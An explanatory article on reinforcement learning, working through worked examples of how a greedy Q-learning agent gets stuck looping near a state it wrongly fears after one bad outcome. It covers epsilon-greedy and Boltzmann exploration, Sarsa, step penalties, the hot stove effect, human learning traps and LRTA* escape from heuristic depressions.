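# How learned action values keep a reinforcement-learning agent looping near a feared state, and how exploration methods free it

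## What are action values, and how does an agent learn and use them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it for game-playing programs, robots, recommendation systems and large language models. After each action, the learner receives a number that rates only that action, and it isn't told which action was correct. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, trace the need for exploration to this kind of feedback, because the learner gets no evidence about actions it never takes. A learner may therefore drop an action it needs after one bad outcome, then go back and forth between harmless places for as long as the program runs. Whether that happens depends on how the learner estimates the value of its actions and how it uses those estimates.

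### States, actions, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the part of the system that makes the choices, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the current *state*, a description of its situation, and picks one of the *actions* available there. The environment then produces a new state and a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search, wait or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. The reward is +1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

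Many tasks consist of *episodes*, such as one game of chess or one run through a maze. An episode ends in a *terminal state*, and the next one starts independently of how the last one ended.

What the agent has to maximise is the *return*: the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, gamma, sets how much less. If the coming rewards are r1, r2, r3 and so on, then

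return = r1 + gamma × r2 + gamma² × r3 + …

With gamma at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 a step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends, which matters for an agent that can walk in circles. The return from now equals the next reward plus gamma times the return from the next step, and everything below relies on this relationship.

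An *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The environment determines the true value that each estimate approximates. An agent that knew the true values could take the action with the highest value in its current state, without planning or a model of its environment.

### The two-room example

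A small environment with two rooms, A and B, and a risky door can show the problem. Every episode starts in A, where the only move leads to B. In B, the agent can go back to A or take the door, which ends the episode with a reward of +10 (probability 0.8) or −10 (probability 0.2). Walking between the rooms gives a reward of 0, and there is no time limit, so an agent could pace between A and B forever for a return of 0.

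The true values follow from what Sutton and Barto call the Bellman optimality equation. The true value of an action is the average reward it brings at once, plus gamma times the true value of the best action in the state it leads to. (If it can lead to several states, one takes the average over them.) Nothing comes after the door, so its value is just the average reward:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

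The door, worth 6, is the best action in B. If going back to A were best, each of the two walking moves would be worth 0.9 times the other, so both would be worth zero, which is less than 6. Moving from A to B is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and going back from B to A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, which is also less than 6.

| State | Action | Reward | What comes next | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
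| A | move to B | 0 | room B | 5.4 |
| B | go back to A | 0 | room A | 4.86 |
| B | take the door | +10 (chance 0.8) or −10 (chance 0.2) | episode ends | 6 |

So the agent should take the door immediately, even though doing so goes badly one time in five. Going back is pointless but still has a value of 4.86, because action values are calculated as if the agent acts well afterwards. Here, that means it walks back to B and then takes the door, two steps late, which multiplies the 6 by 0.81. A single detour therefore loses only 1.14, but an agent that makes the detour every time never takes the door and loses the whole 6.

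### The Q-learning update

The agent has no access to the figures 0.8 and 0.2, and has to estimate the values from what happens to it. The method used here is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. In its basic form it keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. After every step it changes one entry, the one for the action just taken:

Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + alpha [ r + gamma max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

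Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest value in the table for any action in s′ (zero if the episode has ended). The first two terms in the bracket, r + gamma max Q(s′,·), add that reward to the current estimate of the reward still to come. The whole bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between this sum and the old value. The *learning rate*, alpha, is the fraction of that gap that one update closes. When the error is zero, the entry does not change.

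In the two-room example alpha is 0.5 and all values start at 0. In the first episode the agent moves from A to B. The reward is 0 and both values in B are 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. Suppose the agent then takes the door and is lucky:

0 + 0.5 [10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 5

The door's value has gone from 0 to 5, half of the way to the 10 that the agent received. The second episode starts in A again, and now the walk to B does teach something, because the best value in B is no longer 0:

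0 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25

The walk's value rises because it leads to a state where the table holds a good value, even though the walk itself has never earned any reward. In larger environments, good and bad values spread backwards in the same way, one step at a time. Sutton and Barto call this bootstrapping, because one estimate is based on another.

A second lucky door would raise its value to 7.5 and a third to 8.75, well above the true 6. This happens because alpha is constant, so the newest outcome always has half of the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Even a door value of exactly 6 would rise to 8 after a lucky try or fall to −2 after an unlucky one. Weighted by their chances, 8 and −2 average to 6, so the estimate is right on average but keeps fluctuating. A smaller alpha reduces the swings but slows the learning. At 0.1, the same two outcomes would move the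 6 to 6.4 or 4.4. Sutton and Barto point out that a constant learning rate is useful where the environment changes, and that the steadily shrinking rates theorists prefer are rare in applications.

Each update adjusts an old value, so the table must start with some *initial values*. In Q-learning, the designer chooses them. Zero is common, and starting with high values is one remedy for the loop. An action's initial value loses influence only as the agent tries that action. With alpha at 0.5, the door's initial value accounts for half the weight in its estimate after one try and an eighth after three. If the agent never takes the door, the estimate stays at its initial value.

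Most environments of practical interest have too many states for a table, so a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes training as adjusting the network's weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error, averaged over past steps drawn from a memory. A second copy of the network, which changes only slowly, supplies the term max Q(s′,·), which keeps training stable. Like a table, a network has initial values, which are whatever its untrained weights produce.

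### Greedy and epsilon-greedy choice

The update computes action values from experience but doesn't specify how the agent picks its next action. The simplest rule is *greedy choice*, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest current value and breaks ties arbitrarily. On its first visit to room B, a greedy agent chooses arbitrarily between the two actions because both have a value of zero.

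*Epsilon-greedy choice* follows the same rule, except that with a small probability, epsilon, the agent picks at random from all the available actions. The random pick can be the greedy action, so in room B, with two actions and epsilon at 0.1, the agent takes the higher-valued action with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. These random moves do not bias Q-learning's target, because the update uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever the agent does there.

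Sutton and Barto compared greedy and epsilon-greedy action selection on 2,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem had ten actions, noisy rewards, and no states to move between, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The greedy agents settled at an average reward of about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55 or so, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, their first tries of the best action gave poor rewards, and they never returned to it. With epsilon at 0.1, the agents usually found the best action, but they could take it at most 91% of the time because they never stopped making random picks. With epsilon at 0.01, they improved more slowly but would have earned more reward in a longer run.

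Noisy rewards hurt the greedy agents here. Sutton and Barto add that if each action always gave the same reward, one try would reveal its value and greedy choice might well do best. The door in the two-room example has this kind of noise because it is a good action that sometimes looks terrible.

### When the values become correct

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the values in the table converge to the true ones with probability 1 under certain conditions. These include that rewards stay within fixed limits, and that the learning rates for each pair of state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1 divided by the number of times the pair has been tried meets the second condition, but a constant rate does not. The proof covers only values stored in a table, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge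 correctly when they are stored in other ways.

The most important condition, according to Watkins and Dayan, is that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. They concede that this may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal result under a weaker condition. Sutton and Barto agree that any method sure to find the best behaviour in general must meet this requirement.

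The guarantee is looser with a constant learning rate like the 0.5 used here. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, studied learning in which the agent's own changing values steer its choices, as they nearly always do in practice. They proved that the average squared error shrinks quickly at first and then levels off at a floor that is lower when alpha is smaller. Their proof applies to a rule that mixes random picks with a smoothed form of greedy choice. For plain epsilon-greedy choice, they offer only a simulation with 20 states in a ring. In each state, nine actions stay put and earn nothing, while a tenth moves on to the next state and earns 1. The initial values wrongly favoured staying. Learning converged with epsilon at 0.1 but not with purely greedy choice.

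Epsilon-greedy choice meets the behavioural condition as long as the agent keeps returning to every state, because no action's probability ever falls to zero. A designer can also lower epsilon towards zero, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action infinitely many times, so that it ends up both correct and greedy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this scheme for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning whose update uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. These guarantees all concern the limit, however, and Sutton and Barto warn that they reveal little about how well a method works in practice.

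In the two-room example, the agent only has to keep taking the door to meet the condition. It has no alternative to moving from A to B, and going back is harmless to try. Q-learning changes an action's value only when the agent takes that action. If the agent stops taking the door, the door's value stays where the last try left it, even if it is wrong, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

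## How does one bad outcome lock an agent into a loop between safe states?

Suppose the agent in the two-room example always chooses greedily, all its values are 0, and its first try of the door is unlucky. The reward is −10 and the episode ends, so the update gives

0 + 0.5 [−10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = −5

Going through the door earns 6 on average, so the agent's estimate of −5 is now 11 too low. The second episode starts in A, and the agent walks to B. There it compares −5 for the door with 0 for going back, and it goes back. Its only move from A leads to B again, where the two estimates haven't changed. The agent alternates between A and B for as long as the program runs and earns nothing.

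This is a *safe loop*, a cycle among states with little or no penalty that the agent repeats because every way out looks worse. The agent avoids the state behind the door because the action leading into it has a strongly negative learned value. This makes it a *feared state*, though the term doesn't imply that the agent feels fear.

### Why more experience changes nothing

Q-learning runs an update after every step of this walk. The two updates look like this:

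| Step | Reward | 0.9 × best value in the next room | Old value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both errors are zero, so at any learning rate the table holds the same three numbers after a million steps as after the first lap. The two walking values are correct for an agent that never takes the door, since such an agent earns 0. The only badly wrong value that could change the agent's behaviour if corrected is the door's −5, and neither update changes it.

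A bad outcome can start the loop even after several good ones. With alpha at 0.5, an unlucky try halves the door's value and then subtracts 5. The value can never reach 10, so the result is always negative. For example, three lucky tries in a row bring the door to 8.75, and one unlucky try then takes it to −0.625. Going back is worth at least 0, so the agent turns away. The errors in the loop take time to disappear because the walking values still contain some of the earlier good results. Those values shrink towards 0 lap by lap, while the door stays at −0.625. One try in five is unlucky, so a greedy agent with these settings takes the door five times on average before it gives up for good. Only about 11% of such agents would still be using the door after ten tries.

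A smaller learning rate makes a single bad outcome less decisive, but only if the agent has already had some good outcomes. With alpha at 0.1, a bad first try gives the door a value of −1, and the loop begins as before. If the door's value has already reached 6, however, it takes five bad tries in a row to push it below zero (4.4, 2.96, 1.66, 0.50, −0.55).

### What the loop needs

The loop lasts only while the agent chooses greedily, gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take, and has somewhere to stay without penalty.

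The loop lasts only if the agent always chooses greedily. An agent that sometimes picks at random, as in epsilon-greedy choice, will eventually take the door again. One lucky outcome raises the door's value from −5 to 2.5, which is above 0, so the door is the greedy choice from then on.

If the agent stays greedy but the door has a window, then each time the agent turns back, it sees the reward it would have received and updates the door's value. The first +10 it sees ends the loop, however low that value has fallen, because the update halves the old value and adds 5, which gives a positive result for any value above −10. The agent learns this without taking a risk. But the evidence has to be new, because a deep Q-network that kept replaying its one unlucky try from memory would push the door's value further down, towards −10.

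The loop depends just as much on the agent having somewhere to stay without penalty. If B had no way back, the agent would have to take the door in every episode, and its estimate of the door's value would keep fluctuating around 6, even though the agent was greedy and learned only from the results of its own actions. A large enough penalty for going back has a similar effect. With a penalty of 6 for each return to A, the agent would go back twice. Going back would then be worth about −5.1, slightly less than the door's −5, so the agent would take the door. Smaller penalties work more slowly or not at all. A time limit on episodes doesn't help by itself, because the next episode starts in A with the same table.

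*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes this failure in an agent that chooses among gambling machines. After early bad luck with the best machine, a greedy agent plays a mediocre one every time, which leaves the best one "starved of data". The survey adds that settling too early on the wrong machine does more harm the longer the game lasts, so an agent with a long game ahead should explore more. A stuck agent in that game repeats one action, but in the two rooms no single action lets it stay put, so it has to repeat a cycle.

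### Why the agent stays next to the door

The agent still enters room B, where things went wrong, because the Q-learning update takes a maximum. When the agent walks from A to B, the update uses the value of the best action in B, which is the 0 for going back. It ignores the −5, so walking to B keeps its value of 0.

A good value would have spread back to earlier states. After a lucky first door, the value of walking from A to B rose to 2.25 on the next walk. A state passes back only the value of its best exit, so one good exit makes it attractive, and it doesn't look bad until every exit is bad.

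The effect is easier to see in a longer building, with ten rooms in a row and the door in the last one. After an unlucky first try of the door, the agent's table of 19 entries has −5 for that action and 0 for all the others. If the agent breaks ties at random, it wanders up and down the row and keeps coming back to the last room, but it never tries the door again.

Suppose now that the last room had no way back. The next walk into that room would get a value of

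0 + 0.5 [0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0] = −2.25

and from then on the agent would turn round one room earlier. So the agent turns round in the last room that still has a harmless exit, and that room can be right beside the danger.

This behavior is rational. An action value estimates the return from an action, assuming the agent acts well afterwards, and an agent that never takes a bad exit loses nothing by standing next to it. The assumption fails for an agent that makes random moves.

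### Sarsa and the cliff

Sarsa takes those random moves into account. The name comes from the five things that go into each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The rule is

Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + alpha [ r + gamma Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning has the highest value in s′ at that point. Sarsa therefore learns what an action is worth to an agent that goes on behaving as this one does, slips included.

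In the safe loop of a purely greedy agent, the two rules give the same values because the agent's next action is always the one with the highest value. They differ once epsilon is above zero. Suppose the door's value is −5 and the agent picks it at random in B. Sarsa then uses the −5 to update the walk from A to B, lowering the walk's value from 0 to −2.25. This doesn't change the agent's behaviour in the two-room example, since A has only one move. If A had a second harmless exit, the agent would now prefer it, even if the door turned out well, because Sarsa updated the walk before the outcome arrived. The agent would then visit B less often and have fewer chances to try the door at random, so Sarsa can make the loop harder to leave by moving it further from the danger.

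Sutton and Barto show the difference between the two methods with a small grid in which the start and the goal lie at opposite ends of a cliff. An agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns a reward of −1, except that a step over the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are undiscounted, and both agents choose their actions epsilon-greedily, with epsilon at 0.1.

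Q-learning learned the values of the best path, which is the shortest and runs along the edge of the cliff, but its agent occasionally fell off because of its random moves. Sarsa learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid, away from the edge, and its agent earned more reward per episode during learning.

The detour takes a few more moves but loses less reward on average than the path along the edge. With epsilon at 0.1 and four possible moves, each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a random step over it. Each fall loses 100, so the average loss from falls is 2.5 per step, on top of the usual 1 and the reward lost by starting again.

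The Q-learning agent keeps walking along the edge despite repeated falls for the same reason that the agent in the two rooms keeps returning to B. Each fall lowers the value of stepping down from one square, but the best action in that square is still to go right, so the value of entering it doesn't drop. Unlike the door, the cliff is always as bad as the agent estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are both right to avoid it, and they differ only in how much room they leave for their own random moves. Sutton and Barto note that if epsilon gradually fell, both methods would end up on the shortest path.

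### The hot stove effect

The mechanism behind the safe loop also occurs in people and organisations. Denrell and March (2001) described it in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

A learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. It returns to options it overrates, and further experience brings those estimates down, but it avoids options it underrates, so those estimates stay too low. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) gives the example of a weekly lecture series. Someone who happens to hear a boring talk in a good series may never return and will go on believing that the series is boring, while someone who hears a brilliant talk in a boring series will keep coming and soon learn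 that the series is boring.

Denrell and March argue that learning alone can produce the dislike of risk and change that observers often attribute to character or culture. Anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will end up biased against options that at first look worse than they are. This bias affects risky options, whose results vary a lot, and new ones. They also found that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered, but that the learner is then more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

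An agent that values the door at 6 stops choosing it after one unlucky try if alpha is 0.5, but only after five in a row if alpha is 0.1. Slower learning helps as long as the door is a good choice. If the door began to give a reward of −10 every time, the slower agent would lose 50 before it stopped, while the faster one would lose 10.

### Sampling less without stopping

The classic hot stove effect, like the safe loop, assumes that the learner may drop the disliked option completely. Often the learner only chooses it less frequently. A firm that had a bad experience with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it can't fill its posts from elsewhere. Similarly, an epsilon-greedy agent still tries the door occasionally. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias persists in such cases.

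In the first of two periods, the learner tries an option a fixed number of times, k, and averages the results. In the second, it tries the option n more times, where n is at least 1 and depends on that first average. Denrell's main theorem is that if n strictly increases with the first average, the expected average over both periods is lower than the option's true mean, whatever the distribution of the results. If the learner instead took more samples after a low first average, the expected overall average would be too high.

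Denrell's example uses an option with normally distributed results, a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice. If the average is positive, it tries ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The final average then comes out at −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative one. The general formula for a learner that takes h more samples after a positive start and l after a negative one is

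bias = −σ √k (h − l) / [ √(2π) (k + l)(k + h) ]

where σ is the standard deviation. The bias grows in proportion to σ, so noisier options suffer more, and it disappears when h equals l.

Each learner calculates an ordinary average, but early bad results keep more weight in it than early good ones. Suppose each later sample has an expected value of 0. If the first two results average +1 and the learner takes ten more samples, the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the learner takes only one more sample, the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, so the estimates are too low on average.

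Q-learning with a constant alpha doesn't take plain averages, but another of Denrell's theorems covers a learner that starts from the correct value and moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. This is exactly the Q-learning update for an action like the door, which ends the episode. Each further try leaves a fraction 1 − alpha of the earlier error, so after n tries, (1 − alpha) to the power n of it remains. An agent that makes fewer tries after a bad start therefore keeps more of its error.

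We can check this with the door. If its value starts at the true 6 and alpha is 0.5, the first try moves it to 8 or −2, as before. Each later try halves the remaining error on average.

| Further tries after a lucky start | Further tries after an unlucky start | Average final value of the door |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.6 |

With equal sampling, the estimate averages 6, which is correct. Sampling less after bad luck lowers that average, and stopping altogether lowers it further.

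Denrell also studied Bayesian learners, which take sample size into account. They start with a probability distribution over how good the option might be and update it correctly with each result. When the results and the starting distribution are both normal, and the learners take more samples after a good start, most of them still end up with an estimate below the average of the starting distribution. In simulations with the same two-then-ten-or-one rule, 53.4% had a negative final estimate when the variance of the results was 1, and 57.7% when it was 5, although only half of the options had a negative mean. The low estimates are more common but less extreme, because they rest on fewer samples, so the estimates show no bias when averaged over all learners and options.

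These results cover a single option over two periods and leave out chains of states, where Q-learning builds one estimate on another. The bias also fades as samples accumulate, so an agent that rarely takes the door underestimates its value only for a while, whereas an agent in the safe loop never takes the door and so never corrects its estimate.

### Learning traps in people

Psychologists have tested whether people get caught in the same way. Rich and Gureckis recruited 101 participants online to play a beekeeper who visits hives. The cartoon bees varied in four features, such as stripes or spots. Two of these features together determined which bees were dangerous, and a quarter of the varieties were. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned whether a hive was dangerous only if they harvested from it. The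 other group also learned this about the hives they avoided, like an agent that can observe a state without entering it.

After 64 rounds, both groups took a test without feedback. Participants who had seen everything chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own harvests. The second group also thought 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28.2% in the fully informed group, a marginally significant difference. Average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few fully informed participants harvested nearly everywhere and were stung often.

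This mechanism differs from the one in the two rooms because each variety of bee was always safe or always dangerous, so bad luck played no part. Many people seem to have fixed on one feature, avoided every bee that had it, and so never discovered that half of those bees were friendly. Rich and Gureckis reproduced this in a computer model of how people learn categories. The error did not develop when the model received the same amount of feedback but on randomly chosen hives, so it came from the link between avoiding a hive and learning nothing about it. Rich and Gureckis also caution that the simple version of the effect, with one option and noisy results, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

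Later experiments support the one-feature version. In *The limits of learning* (2018), the same two psychologists use *learning trap* to mean a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. They found that people fell into the trap even when the experimenters changed the task to try to prevent it. Liu and colleagues (2025) note that the trap persists when people have many chances to disprove their rule. *The role of attentional processes*, an eye-tracking study with 324 participants, again found that many people used one feature and missed rewards as a result.

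People are not purely greedy, however. In the first rounds of the bee experiment, participants who had to harvest in order to learn harvested more than the others, which suggests that they valued the information. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* describes a similar task in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better.

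## Will the agent escape by itself, and how long does it take?

A purely greedy agent in the two-room example never leaves the safe loop. But an agent can escape without a special exploration method if it sometimes moves at random or if every step carries a small penalty. How long this takes depends on how many feared moves lie between the agent and the goal, how low the agent values those moves, and how heavily it discounts future rewards.

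### Random moves

With epsilon at 0.1, the agent in room B retries the door with probability 0.05, or once in 20 visits on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the general result that over t rounds with A actions, epsilon-greedy choice tries each action roughly epsilon × t / A times, however low its estimated value.

One lucky result raises the door's value from −5 to 2.5, which ends the loop. A lucky result still ends the loop after an unlucky retry has lowered the value to −7.5. Four in five tries are lucky, so the agent escapes after an average of 20 / 0.8 = 25 visits to B.

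With alpha at 0.5, the escape doesn't last, because every unlucky try starts another wait of about 25 visits. The agent takes the door about five times between waits. It takes the door on only about one in five visits to B, though it should take it every time. A smaller alpha helps a lot. At 0.1, the agent turns away from a door valued at 6 only after five bad tries in a row, a 1 in 3,125 chance.

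The random choices in epsilon-greedy exploration don't depend on how bad the feared action looks. Another common rule, Boltzmann exploration, picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where the "temperature" T sets the amount of randomness. With T at 1 and going back worth 0, the agent would try a door valued at −5 about once in 150 visits. Each unlucky retry would lower the door's value and make the next retry much rarer. At −7.5, the agent would try the door about once in 1,800 visits.

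### Why random moves fail on wide fears

Suppose a corridor replaces the door, and crossing it takes k risky moves, with the option to turn back after each one. The greedy choice is always to turn back, so the agent must pick the forward move at random k times in a row. The chance per attempt is 0.05 to the power k: 1 in 400 for two moves, 1 in 8,000 for three and 1 in 3.2 million for five. Going back and forth inside the corridor improves these odds only slightly, to about 1 in 7,600 for three moves.

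Half-finished crossings don't help much either. If each risky move gives a reward of −5 and the last one also gives +100, crossing a corridor of three moves is worth about 67. But an agent that takes one step in and turns back receives only the −5, so the value of that step stays at −5. Even if the danger has gone, each harmless first step only halves the learned value, to −2.5, then −1.25 and so on. The value never rises above 0, the value of turning back, until the agent has reached the far end.

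Random moves can therefore get the agent past a narrow feared region, but they fail when the region is wide. *Agent Spaces* (2021) states more generally that the probability of a path falls exponentially with the number of actions that depart from the agent's usual behaviour. One advantage, according to the paper, is that the states the agent discovers are close to what it already does, which may make them easier to learn from. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) notes that with either epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann exploration, exploration time may grow exponentially with the number of states, even though Q-learning eventually converges.

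*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows the effect on an open grid. The agent starts at the top centre, and its greedy choice is to walk straight down. With epsilon at 0.5 or less, it rarely leaves a narrow band around that line. Even an agent that moves entirely at random needs many steps to reach the bottom corners, because its moves keep cancelling out.

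One remedy is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps. If a quarter of these repeats lasted three steps or more, the agent would cross the three-move corridor on about one visit in 80. But it would also walk further into real dangers, and repeating one action doesn't help if the corridor bends.

Escape time depends on the number of exits as well as their distance. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues, 2025) studies planning programs that get stuck where their estimates give no useful guidance. If a random walk of at most L steps gets out with probability p, restarting such walks until one succeeds takes at most L/p + 1 steps on average. For the three-move corridor, this bound is about 24,000 steps.

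One of their examples is a branching tree with four choices at each point and 4,096 states at depth six, some of which are exits. With a single exit, six-step random walks may need about 24,600 steps on average, whereas checking the states systematically, level by level, takes about 3,400. With 64 exits, random walks are faster, since the formulas give at most 385 steps for them and about 1,430 for the systematic search.

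Raising epsilon shortens the wait, but the agent goes on making random moves after it has found the goal. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models this trade-off for a distant reward. A more distant reward takes more exploration to find and makes up a smaller share of the agent's total reward. When a reward of 2.5 lay ten steps away, the best exploration rate was zero. Doubling the reward or halving the distance made some exploration worthwhile.

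### A cost for every step

A step penalty works differently, because it lowers the learned values of the actions in the loop. Suppose each walk between the rooms now gives a reward of −1, while the door's outcomes stay the same. The agent is purely greedy again, with alpha at 0.5, gamma at 0.9 and all values starting at 0.

In the first episode, the walk to B gets a value of −0.5, and the unlucky door gets −5. In the second episode, the agent walks to B again. Going back still has a value of 0, so the update for the walk gives

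−0.5 + 0.5 [−1 + 0.9 × 0 − (−0.5)] = −0.75

The agent compares 0 with −5 and goes back, which gives

0 + 0.5 [−1 + 0.9 × (−0.75) − 0] = −0.84

The next walk to B starts from −0.75 and takes the new −0.84 into account, so it falls to −1.25. Going back then falls to −1.48. Each walking value now pulls the other one down:

| Round trip | Value of A to B | Value of going back to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −0.84 |
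| 2 | −1.25 | −1.48 |
| 3 | −1.79 | −2.05 |
| 5 | −2.81 | −3.05 |
| 8 | −4.12 | −4.32 |
| 9 | −4.50 | −4.68 |
| 10 | −4.86 | −5.03 |

After the tenth return, the learned value of going back is lower than the door's −5. The agent walks to B once more and takes the door, without making any random moves. It has made 21 moves since the start of the second episode and received a total of −21 in step penalties.

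If the door leads to a good outcome this time, its value rises to 2.5 and the agent keeps using it until the next bad outcome. If the outcome is bad, the door's value falls to −7.5 and the agent makes another ten round trips before trying it again. A third bad outcome would add about ten more. The door's value can approach −10 but never reach it, while the loop's values keep falling towards −10. The loop's values therefore always drop below the door's eventually, and the agent tries the door again, so it is never stuck permanently.

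### Where the loop's value stops falling

The floor of −10 comes from discounting. An agent that walks back and forth forever pays the step cost c at every step, so its return is

−c − gamma × c − gamma² × c − … = −c / (1 − gamma)

With c = 1 and gamma = 0.9, this is −1 / 0.1 = −10. The greedy agent retries a feared action only if the action's value is above this lower bound.

If the door's bad outcome were −30 instead of −10, one unlucky first try would give the door a value of −15. The loop's values would level off at −10, so the agent would never try the door again, even though the door would still be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. The agent would try again only if the step cost were above 1.5, which is 15 × (1 − gamma). For the original door, which has a value of −5 after an unlucky first try, a step cost above 0.5 is enough.

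The discount factor, gamma, matters just as much. An agent that discounts heavily gives little weight to later steps, so its value for pacing never falls very low, even if it paces forever. With a step cost of 1, the floor is −2 when gamma is 0.5 and −5 when gamma is 0.8, so the agent doesn't retry a door valued at −5 in either case. At 0.95 the floor is −20, which is low enough for the agent to retry the door at −15, and at 0.99 it is −100. A higher gamma also shortens the wait slightly. At 0.99, the value of going back drops below −5 after eight round trips instead of ten.

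However, penalizing each step changes the task. If the door always gave −10, an agent penalized 2 per step would be right to take it, because pacing forever would give a return of −20. If the penalty is too high, the agent will accept real harm to end the episode. A moderate penalty can make exploration tractable, because it makes starting values of 0 optimistic.

### A possible case of outdated fear

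A Stack Overflow user, AlexConfused, described an agent that may have been caught in this way. It was a Q-learning agent trained on a grid with a reward of 100 in the middle. Every cell next to the goal gave −100 except the one below it, so the agent learned to arrive from below. AlexConfused then moved the penalty from the cell above the goal, which now gave 0, to the cell below, and continued training the agent with the action values it had already learned. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent now took up to three minutes to find the goal. It spent much of that time bouncing between two cells in a corner, even though 20% of its moves were random.

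The agent had learned to avoid the cell above the goal, and only a random step into that cell could correct its outdated value. That would explain why the agent didn't use the new route. But the bouncing happened far from the goal, and one person who replied suggested that a missing discount factor was the cause. With gamma at 1 and no step cost, two cells with high values left over from the old route could keep each other's values high indefinitely. The agent would then be stuck because of outdated high values rather than outdated low ones. AlexConfused gave no code, learning rate or discount factor, so the cause is unclear. A step cost would have lowered the values in either kind of loop.

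### The same process in real-time search

Researchers in route-finding have studied escape by rising costs since Richard Korf introduced *Learning Real-Time A\**, or LRTA\*, in 1990. An LRTA\* agent has to reach a goal, such as a place on a game map, and can look only at neighbouring cells before each move. For every cell s, it stores an estimate h(s) of the remaining distance to the goal. At each step it does two things:

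1. It finds the neighbour s′ with the lowest total of the cost of moving there plus h(s′).
2. It sets h(s) to that total and moves to s′.

LRTA\* closely resembles the greedy agent with a step cost. Its estimate h corresponds to a value with the sign reversed, its learning rate is 1 and it has no discounting. Sturtevant and Bulitko (2016), in *Scrubbing During Learning In Real-time Heuristic Search*, note that LRTA\* is a special case of a class of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

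Without discounting, the loop's value can fall without limit, so the agent always gets out. *Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (2024), a paper on planning routes for many agents at once, gives a short proof. Suppose the agent went round a cycle without changing any cell's estimated cost to the goal. Each cell's estimate would equal the cost of the next move plus the next cell's estimate, so the estimates would fall with every move. After one lap, the first cell's estimate would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible. So at least one estimate rises on every lap, and the agent eventually leaves. The proof assumes a finite map on which the agent can reverse every move, every move has a positive cost, all estimates are finite and the agent can reach the goal from everywhere.

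The number of moves needed to escape also grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the map. On a map with N cells where every move has length 1, LRTA\* needs at most N²/2 − N/2 moves, a bound that Sturtevant and Bulitko take from earlier work. For ten cells, this is 45 moves.

The LRTA\* agent instead gets stuck because the cells around it look closer to the goal than they are. Its starting estimates are never too high, so the way out doesn't look worse than it is. A *heuristic depression* is a region where the estimates are too low compared with those at its border.

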